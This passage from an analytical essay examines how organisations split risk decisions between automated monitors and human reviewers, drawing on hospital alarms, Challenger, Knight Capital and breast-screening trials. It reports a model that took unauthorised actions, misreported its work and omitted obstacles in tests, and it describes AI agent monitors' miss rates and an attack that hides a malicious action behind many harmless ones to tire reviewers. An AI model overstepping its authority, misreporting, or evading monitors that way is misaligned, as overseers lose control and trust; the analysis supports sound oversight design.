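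An organisation could usefully combine the three. ALARP requires it to consider whether it has done enough to reduce a risk, which a matrix alone does not. The American standard identifies who must sign. Article 14 requires that someone be able to stop the system after that. All three still require judgement, because people have to choose *k*, draw the matrix or decide what "acceptable" means.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve a model

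OpenAI went through some of these steps in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. It also sometimes failed to report its own actions accurately. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the article does not identify.

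Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it described its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also said that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Tests can measure both, but they can't determine how much risk is worth accepting for more persistence.

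OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier model, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

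This fault resembles one of the reasons Jain gave for shelving GPT-6.1. It may be less serious, since leaving out an obstacle is not the same as misreporting an action, and OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards in the meantime. But these accounts give no threshold for either decision, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or OpenAI accepted more risk the second time. That would be much easier to judge if a company recorded its limit and reasons before testing.

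### Can a machine answer for the result?

The main argument for leaving risk acceptance to people is that a machine can't answer for the result. Accepting a risk includes agreeing to explain the decision, compensate anyone harmed and face a penalty if the decision was negligent. A machine has no money or career to lose, and punishing it would achieve nothing. So a machine can carry out a decision to take a risk, but it can't accept the risk in this sense.

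One could reply that responsibility depends on law. A company isn't a human being, but it can own property, pay damages and lose its licence. A legislature could require every autonomous system to carry insurance, and in 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a form of legal status for the most sophisticated robots. Such measures could settle who pays, but it is harder to see how they would deter careless decisions unless the cost fell on people who could have decided differently.

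A more practical objection is that organisations already let software make risky decisions within limits. Banks let it approve loans, and brokers let it place orders far faster than anyone could check them. This is consistent with the responsibility argument, because the people who set the limits accept a whole class of risks in advance. That argument requires someone to answer for each decision, but that person need not make it.

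Whoever sets such a limit has to consider the total risk as well as the risk in each case. Suppose the hospital lets software move any patient when the added risk of death is no more than 1 in 2,500. Each move looks safe, but 5,000 moves a year at that limit would cause two extra deaths on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one. The consultant who approves the rule is accepting that yearly risk, and probably needs to set a limit on it too.

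A risk limit also has to be linked to controls that can stop the software. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in a 2013 order that the account collecting the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but that Knight had not linked it to automatic controls that would stop the trading. The software could therefore take on far more risk than anyone had accepted. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

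### Responsibility without control

The argument also gives little guidance on which person should be held responsible. Blame can fall on someone who had little control over the system, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The EDPS describes a case from March 2018 in which an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time, and that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers were paying attention.

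Prosecutors decided Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, because she was watching a programme, which is more than a lapse in vigilance. But Uber had given her a job that people do badly, and she had no say in how the car detected pedestrians or whether one person was enough to supervise it. The people who chose that arrangement accepted a risk, whether or not they wrote it down.

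An organisation can guard against this by making each person named on a risk record responsible only for what they could have changed. A nurse can answer for ignoring an alert she saw, but the person who decided that one nurse would cover thirty beds should answer for the alerts she had no time to see.

### How engineers came to accept a known fault

Real authority and full responsibility don't guarantee good decisions. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers knew for years that gas was damaging the rings and repeatedly judged the damage acceptable.

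The shuttle's original design did not allow for any O-ring damage. When engineers first found some, in 1981, they ran tests and concluded that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers again explained it and concluded that some margin remained. Each flight that returned safely became evidence for accepting the next. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". She argues that the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, including its formal process for accepting risks, which documented the growing acceptance of damage but did not stop it.

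A standard based on past experience can loosen a lot in small steps. If engineers always accept up to 20% more damage than the worst they have already accepted, and each flight reaches the new limit, they will be accepting two and a half times the original damage after five flights. Software that compared each flight with a fixed limit would avoid this drift, but a limit offers little protection if the person under pressure to proceed can lift it alone. NASA had a similar limit in 1985, when it placed a formal constraint on launches because of the joint. The manager of the booster project then waived it for later flights, including *Challenger*'s last.

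The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster maker, recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold might stiffen the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The discussion had focused on flights with O-ring damage, which had happened in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also examined the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage or leaks on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage. The pattern looks somewhat stronger than it was because the dividing line was chosen afterwards,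 but a simple program could have made the comparison before the launch.

Vaughan's account therefore supports giving machines more of the work around risk acceptance, such as assembling all the evidence and comparing it with the original limit, but not letting them decide whether to launch. The damage data could show that cold was dangerous, but someone still had to decide how much danger to the crew was acceptable to avoid a delay.

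### Oversight that exists mainly in policy

Ben Green makes a more general criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors. He also found that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.

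Several cases in the EDPS report fit this description. In Poland, an algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials had to review automated claims that people owed the welfare system money. Performance targets rewarded the number of notices officials issued, and many processed the notices without a proper review. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

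The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from work by Sterz and colleagues. A person needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system's decision, freedom to override it, and intentions that suit the role. The Robodebt staff had the power to override the system but worked towards the wrong goal. The fourth condition therefore depends partly on what the organisation rewards, which a better screen or a training course won't change.

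Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight will work. The public or its representatives would review that justification before the agency could proceed. This moves the main human decision from individual cases to the choice of system, where people have more time and can consider whether the system's objective is right. It would have suited the cost algorithm, because the fault was in what the algorithm predicted, and reviewing single patients was unlikely to reveal that. But reviewers can't anticipate everything that happens after the algorithm is in use, so the agency would also need the authority to withdraw its approval and a stated condition for doing so.

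## Choosing which cases go to a specialist

A policy of sending difficult cases to a specialist must define "difficult" with a rule that the automated monitor can apply to every case as it arrives. The rule must cover what triggers a referral, how likely harm must be, how many cases a specialist can take, what the specialist receives with each case, and what happens if the specialist doesn't answer.

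### Triggers for the four judgements

A single risk score can't distinguish a patient whose sensor has slipped from one receiving comfort care, so each judgement needs its own trigger. This table lists some possible triggers.

| Judgement | Trigger on the ward | Trigger for an AI coding agent | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | The care plan limits treatment | The action is irreversible and the user's request doesn't clearly cover it | The patient's doctor, with the patient; the agent's user |
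| Unfamiliar context | The patient has a device or drug that is missing from the monitor's data | The agent is using a tool that nobody has tested with the monitor | Someone who has handled similar cases |
| Conflicting evidence | Two readings differ by more than their usual errors, and repeating them doesn't help | The agent reports success but the system's log shows an error | Someone who can get further evidence |
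| Risk acceptance | The added risk exceeds the hospital's limit, or an earlier acceptance has expired | The action would change a live system beyond agreed limits | Someone with authority to accept that risk |

Anthropic's analysis of its classifier's mistakes suggests that a trigger for objectives would be useful. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the agent took this as permission to overwrite the shared copy's history. A stricter risk score wouldn't help, because the classifier had already identified the danger. Only the user knows what she meant. However, Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm, so a trigger of this kind could produce many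 unnecessary questions.

The monitor should pass questions about objectives and risk acceptance to a person even when harm is unlikely, because that person has the authority to decide them. An organisation can reduce the number of these questions by settling some in advance. For example, if a doctor records at admission that a patient's care aims at comfort, the monitor can apply that decision whenever the patient's oxygen falls.

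Some monitors can also answer "cannot tell". *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, argues that this answer should not automatically trigger a referral, since it may be the correct verdict on the case. The researchers expected automatic referral to waste reviewers' time. In their test, automatic referral sent an average of 48.9% of cases to people, compared with 53.0% under a rule that used a separate signal, so separating the verdict from the decision to refer may matter less in practice.

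### When a referral is worth its cost

For ordinary alerts, unfamiliar contexts and conflicting evidence, an organisation can set a threshold by comparing the harm that a review prevents with what the review costs. It should refer a case when

*p* × *h* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*.

Here *p* is the chance that the case is harmful, *h* is the chance that the reviewer stops it if it is, and *L* is the loss if it goes ahead. On the other side, *c* is the cost of the review, *f* is the chance that she wrongly stops a harmless case, and *D* is the cost of doing so. This extends the earlier rule for when a check is worth making by including the cost of stopping harmless cases. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

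*p* > (*c* + *fD*) / (*hL* + *fD*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *L* is 5,000, *c* is 20, *f* is 0.02 and *D* is 100. A reviewer who stops 80% of harmful cases is worth consulting when the chance of harm exceeds about 0.55%. If she stops only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the threshold rises to about 3.2%. To set a sensible threshold, an organisation therefore needs to know how good the reviewer is as well as the monitor's scores.

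### An example with one filter or two

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for a two-stage classifier. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer on each action and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, a slower stage reasons through the same information before deciding. The second stage removes most of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

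Assume that 10 actions in every 10,000 are dangerous. Anthropic's rates would then produce these results:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Alerts | about 858 | about 48 |
| Dangerous actions among the alerts | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Alert precision | 1.1% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Adding the slower stage cuts the number of alerts by 94% and misses about one more dangerous action. With the illustrative costs, the average benefit and cost of reviewing an alert are:

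| Reviewer | Alert from the fast filter | Alert after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 80% of dangerous actions | Benefit 44, cost 22 | Benefit 688, cost 22 |
| Stops 13.6% | Benefit 7, cost 22 | Benefit 117, cost 22 |

Review of the fast filter's alerts pays only with the better reviewer, while review after both stages pays with either.

Even for the better reviewer, the fast filter's 858 alerts are worth reviewing on average only because they include the 48 that the slower stage would keep. The slower stage would clear the other 810 or so, which contain only about one dangerous action. Having her review each of those would cost 22 and prevent an average loss of about 5, so they would be worth reviewing only if a dangerous action cost more than about 21,000.

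The results also depend on the assumed base rate. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, alert precision after both stages would fall to about 2%. Review would still be worthwhile with the better reviewer but not with the weaker one.

The miss rates are much less certain than the false alarm rates. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but measured these misses on only 52 dangerous actions. A 17% miss rate is about 9 in 52, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The slower stage examines only actions that the filter has already flagged, so it can't reduce misses, but the number of misses it adds could be well above or below one.

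### Blocking without asking

The referral rule compares a review with letting the action go ahead. The monitor could also block the action without asking anyone, which costs nothing if the action is dangerous and *D* if it is harmless. With the same illustrative values, the average cost of each choice is:

| Choice | Alert from the fast filter | Alert after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the action | 54 | 860 |
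| Block the action | 99 | 83 |
| Refer to the better reviewer | 33 | 194 |
| Refer to the weaker reviewer | 69 | 765 |

After both stages, blocking has a lower expected loss than asking even the better reviewer, because she would still let a fifth of the dangerous actions through. Asking her is the best choice only when the chance of harm is between about 0.55% and 7%. Below that range it is better to allow the action, and above it to block. With these values, asking the weaker reviewer is not the best choice at any probability.

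Claude Code mostly works this way. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to one retry, so *D* is small. Hospitals have less use for this option because a monitor can't stop a patient from deteriorating, and withholding a treatment may do as much harm as giving it.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

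The calculations above keep *h* fixed, but a reviewer's performance may depend on how many alerts she gets. Hospitals have long studied this problem as alarm fatigue, in which staff become desensitised to frequent alarms and respond late or not at all.

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that had signaled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false.

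A true alarm may not need a response either. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Counting alarms for those brief episodes as successes would make the monitor look more useful to a nurse than it was. A better measure for referrals is the share of alerts that lead to a necessary action.

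Drew and colleagues also describe a death that newspapers reported in 2010. The patient's monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before his heart stopped, and none of the staff on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 551 hours of care by 38 nurses in a children's hospital. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, and the median response time was 10.4 minutes after adjustment for other factors. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took only 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms. They were evidently judging which alarms mattered, so a slow median response doesn't prove they had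 stopped listening. Response times also rose by 15% with every hour of a shift, which looks more like fatigue, although nurses' other work may also change during a shift.

Setting alarm limits for each patient can reduce unnecessary alarms. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies. In one, adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut the alarms that needed no action by up to 43%. In another, alarms increased after nurses tailored the limits. Few of the studies measured whether patients did better, which is a serious gap because wider limits can also silence alarms that matter.

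Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, also found mixed results. They could not show that programmes combining several measures work better than single measures, and found little evidence on whether improvements last. The hospital research gives good reason to limit false alarms but doesn't establish how many a nurse can safely handle.

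### How many cases a reviewer can take

An organisation can start with the time available. At five minutes each, the fast filter's 858 alerts would take about 72 hours to review, while the 48 left after both stages would take about four. It shouldn't plan to fill all of a reviewer's time, because cases arrive unevenly and a queue builds up. In a standard model with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times,

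average wait = average review time × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of her time that reviews take up. With five-minute reviews, a case waits 5 minutes on average if she is busy half the time, 20 minutes if she is busy 80% of the time, and 95 minutes at 95%.

If the reviewer has no spare time, each new referral displaces another case, so the organisation should add the value of reviewing the displaced case to *c*. This raises the threshold, so she spends her time where it prevents the most harm.

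But raising the threshold also lets more risky cases through. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend capping each reviewer's load, with a separate cap for each level of risk. If referrals exceed the cap, the organisation has to slow the process, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people still review actions that are novel, irreversible or likely to have a large effect. This approach is a better response to overload than quietly letting more risky cases through, although a hospital can't pause patient care and may have to pay for more staff.

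A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how too many referrals could reduce safety. It combines a guard's real risk scores for 125 deliberately difficult agent actions with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a fixed number of reviews. Each additional review then lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before she tires | Best share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the guard refers everything |
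|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. In another simulation, the reviewer tired after 25 reviews, and an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, and never when the guard referred 26%.

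As the paper acknowledges, these results come from an assumed fatigue curve, not from measurements of real people. If a reviewer tired more slowly or took breaks, the best share of actions to refer would be higher.

An experiment with AI monitors provides some support for selective referral. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which sending selected cases to people caught about 15% more true positives than having people oversee everything, at a 1% false alarm rate in both.

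A reviewer's capacity can also change from one hour to the next. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarine crews who handle cybersecurity alerts alongside their other duties. It would estimate how busy the crew is from information the submarine already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. Depending on the risk and the crew's capacity, the system would handle an alert alone, show someone its riskiest step, request a full review, or send it to a team on shore.

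But an attack might also do the most damage during busy periods, so Conklin and colleagues estimate the chance of an attack separately and lower the threshold whenever the submarine is communicating with the outside world. They have not tested the design on people, and they describe its central claim, that these records can predict how well a crew reviews alerts, as a hypothesis.

### Software that learns when to ask

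Engineers can also train software to decide which cases to refer, a method called learning to defer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. In addition to the model that answers each case, developers train a gate that decides whether to use the model's answer or a person's. If *g* is 1 when the model answers and 0 when the person does, training tries to minimise the average of

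*g* × (1 if the model is wrong) + (1 − *g*) × (1 if the person is wrong).

The gate therefore learns to refer cases where the person is more likely to be right than the model, which may not be the cases where the model is least certain. Suppose a model reads one kind of scan correctly 60% of the time and a doctor 55%. On another kind, the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 97%. A rule that refers the cases where the model is least certain would send the doctor the first kind and make the results worse. A well-trained gate would send the doctor the second kind.

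To train the gate, developers need records of the specialist's decisions as well as the correct answers. Early methods also assumed that the specialist was always available and equally accurate all day. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this problem by dividing cases among several experts, each with different error rates and a limit on how many cases they could take. The method still assumed that an expert's error rates stay the same as the work builds up.

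Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their gate accounts for how many cases the person has already handled, because the person's accuracy rises briefly during warm-up, then falls towards a minimum. If the gate refers too many cases during training, a penalty on further referrals rises until the gate keeps to the limit, much as a full queue raises *c* in the referral rule.

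In one test, the model classified images into 100 categories with 65% accuracy. The person's accuracy peaked at 80% to 100% and eventually fell to 40% to 50%, so she did better than the model when fresh and worse when tired. Zhang and colleagues report that their method was more accurate than four earlier ones on all four image sets they tested, whatever share of the cases the model handled.

But these tests used a simulated reviewer that, at any given level of fatigue, was equally likely to get an easy image or a hard one wrong. Real specialists make more mistakes on hard cases. The simulated reviewer also recovered only between sessions, so the tests can't show whether a ten-minute break would help more than a better gate. The results are a good reason to try the method with real reviewers, but it may not work as well with them.

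### Errors the monitor makes with confidence

Many referral rules send people the cases where a model's probability is close to 50%. These rules miss cases where the model is confident and wrong. The pulse-pressure model described earlier gives a probability of deterioration between 10% and 90% only when pulse pressure is between about 30 and 45. A patient with a long-standing leak in a heart valve might have a pulse pressure of 80. The model would put his chance of deterioration at about three in a million, even if his heart was failing, so a rule based on uncertainty would never refer him.

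Lowering the threshold to catch such errors also flags many safe actions. On the 125 difficult actions in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the guard could catch every dangerous action only by flagging almost all the safe ones as well. Some dangerous actions scored as low as safe ones, so no threshold could separate them.

A check for unfamiliar inputs would catch some confident errors, including the patient with the leaking valve, but not those where the data looks normal. The organisation can look for those errors by also sending the reviewer a random sample of the cases the monitor passed.

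Suppose a coding agent starts using a new backup tool for one action in 200. The tool can delete old files permanently, but the classifier passes every use with high confidence. A reviewer who examines 20 randomly chosen actions a day would first see the tool after ten days on average, and have about a 95% chance of seeing it within 30 days. If she recognises the danger, the organisation can add a trigger that refers every later use for review.

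Random sampling is much worse at catching isolated errors. In the two-stage example, the classifier passes nearly 10,000 actions, of which about 1.7 are dangerous. A random sample of 100 of these would have less than a 2% chance of including a dangerous one. Sampling can therefore help find a recurring weakness, but it can't replace the monitor's alerts.

Reviewing randomly chosen cases is especially useful for software that learns from reviewers' decisions. As *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out, such software gets human feedback only on the cases it refers. If it wrongly learns to pass one kind of case, it stops receiving the corrections that would change its behaviour. Conklin and colleagues propose forced random reviews for a related reason, to keep the operator from approving everything by habit. They also propose recording every case the software handles alone.

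An organisation should set aside part of the reviewer's time for checking a sample of the cases that the monitor classifies as safe. Otherwise the reviewer will probably drop the sample first on a busy day, because these cases always look less urgent than alerts.

### What to send with each case

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a reviewer who receives only a risk score has to either investigate the case from the beginning or trust the monitor. The paper recommends giving her a specific claim to check, the name of the person responsible, and a statement of what the system has paused while it waits for her.

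The specialist may also need facts that the monitor doesn't have. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which players decided whether to approve an agent's commands. One command opened a file of personal settings, which is fairly harmless for some developers, but others keep passwords for online services there. Players couldn't tell whether this file contained passwords, so even a careful player might have answered wrongly. A useful referral would have included that fact without displaying the passwords.

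On the ward, a referral about conflicting evidence might read: "Bed 12. Finger sensor 80%, blood sample ten minutes ago 96%, breathing normal. Nobody has tried the sensor on his other hand. Is his oxygen low? If you do not reply within two minutes, the nurse in charge will be called." The message includes the question, the evidence on both sides, and a quick check to try. It leaves out the monitor's conclusion to guard against automation bias.

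### If nobody answers

Each referral needs a time limit, a second person to ask, and a default action if neither person responds. Silence shouldn't count as approval for anything irreversible, because a system that acts unless someone objects within a minute will go ahead whenever the reviewer is away.

Claude Code has a rule of this kind. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks the user. If it can't ask anyone, the process ends. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would be extremely unlikely, so a run of three probably means the agent keeps trying something dangerous or the classifier has misunderstood the task. Reaching the limit of 20 is less informative in a long session, because false alarms alone would trigger it after about 5,000 harmless actions on average.

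When no specialist responds, stopping is a sensible default for software that can start again later. On a hospital ward, the right default depends on the decision to be made. If nobody answers an alarm for a lethal heart rhythm, the monitor should call the emergency team. If no senior doctor is available to accept the risk of moving a patient out of a monitored bed, the patient should stay there. This protects him but makes the sicker patient who needs the bed wait, so the hospital also needs a second doctor with the authority to decide.

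## Checking that the division works

A sensible referral rule doesn't guarantee that a machine and a specialist will do better together than either would alone. In experiments they often do worse, so an organisation has to test its own arrangement.

### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

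Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). An organisation that only compares its staff with and without the software will therefore usually see an improvement, and may not notice that the software alone would have done even better.

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
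|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People chose between fixed options | −0.27 |
| People created something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People were better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI was better alone | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Most monitoring decisions are of the first kind.

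One study tested people and an AI on several tasks using the same set-up. People scored 55% alone on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. On classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI's answer.

The comparison is slightly harsh, because the better of two measured scores is sometimes better only by luck. More importantly, in over 95% of these systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas the fourfold proposal gives the person and the AI different work. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of a task to each in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rule out a loss. The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence against having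 a specialist confirm every conclusion of a more accurate machine, but it gives little evidence about dividing the work between them.

All the AI systems in that analysis predate 2025. The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. They again find that people and AI together do better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two does better alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from the 171 results that also included the AI alone.

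In the newer experiments, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. That is encouraging for the proposal, but the researchers call the finding exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

AI agents also searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, so it is more certain that there is a loss than how large it is.

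### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence on how well a whole division of work performs in practice comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening or screening supported by software. In standard screening, two radiologists read each examination. In the software-supported group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists.

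*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) gives the screening results. The last row of this table is calculated from rates in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026). Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. Screening either missed them or took place before they could be seen.

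| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI screening therefore stayed within the limit, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

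Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. They calculate sensitivity as the share of cancers that screening found, out of those cancers plus the interval cancers that appeared later. Finding any extra cancer raises this figure, even one that would never have harmed the woman.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, and the second number is uncertain. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would have surfaced only after those two years, in which case finding them early could still help. Others may have been harmless. Springer Medicine reports that two commentators raised this question about the trial's earlier results, because the AI group had more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In the final count, the AI group had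 68 in situ cancers and the comparison group had 45. Following the women through later screenings would help to show whether the extra cancers were harmless.

MASAI doesn't show whether radiologists or software are better at reading mammograms. It had no group in which the software decided alone, and the radiologists in the AI group knew its scores. They may have found more cancers because of the highlighting, or because they knew from a high score that cancer was more likely than usual in that examination. The trial tested these features together, so it can't separate their effects.

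Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to comparing the two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the study's radiologists did not see the AI's results, and that any examination above a set risk score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had selected it. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, AI alone and AI with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists. But people still reviewed the AI's selections at the consensus meeting, so the study didn't quite test a machine working alone.

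MASAI is strong evidence that software can set how much human attention each case gets. At least one radiologist read every examination, so it provides no evidence for letting software clear cases without human review.

### Running both on the same cases

Few organisations can run a trial of this size, and smaller trials may reveal little. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of MASAI's first 80,033 women could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference in cancers found. Testing the machine, the specialist and the two together on the same past cases requires far fewer cases, because differences between patients no longer obscure the result.

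The organisation first needs to decide what it expects of the specialist. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe three increasingly demanding standards. Under the first, a person only has to take over when the system fails. Under the second, the person must also detect the system's errors. Under the third, the person must intervene so selectively that the two together outperform either alone. They also warn that oversight can introduce errors of its own.

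Testing the automated system alone isn't enough to decide how to divide the work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from *READY or Not* in which two systems working without people differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%.

The most useful record lists the decisions the specialist changed. It should count both her added detections (harmful cases the monitor missed) and her wrongful overrides (correct decisions she reversed). Suppose an organisation runs a test on 2,000 past cases, deliberately including 200 harmful ones. The monitor alone stops 170 of the harmful cases and 90 of the harmless ones. The last column shows what the same error rates would produce in ordinary work, where only 1% of cases are harmful.

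| What the specialist did | Test: 200 of 2,000 harmful | Ordinary work: 20 of 2,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped a harmful case the monitor allowed | 12 | 1.2 |
| Stopped a harmless case the monitor allowed | 20 | 22 |
| Released a harmful case the monitor stopped | 9 | 0.9 |
| Released a harmless case the monitor stopped | 72 | 79 |

Totals alone would show that she raised the number of harmful cases stopped from 170 to 173, but not that she released nine. The advantage of 12 over 9 could easily be luck. If she were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least this uneven would happen about two times in three.

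Reviewing a group of cases is worth its cost when

(*A* − *W*) × *L* + (*R* − *S*) × *D* > *N* × *c*,

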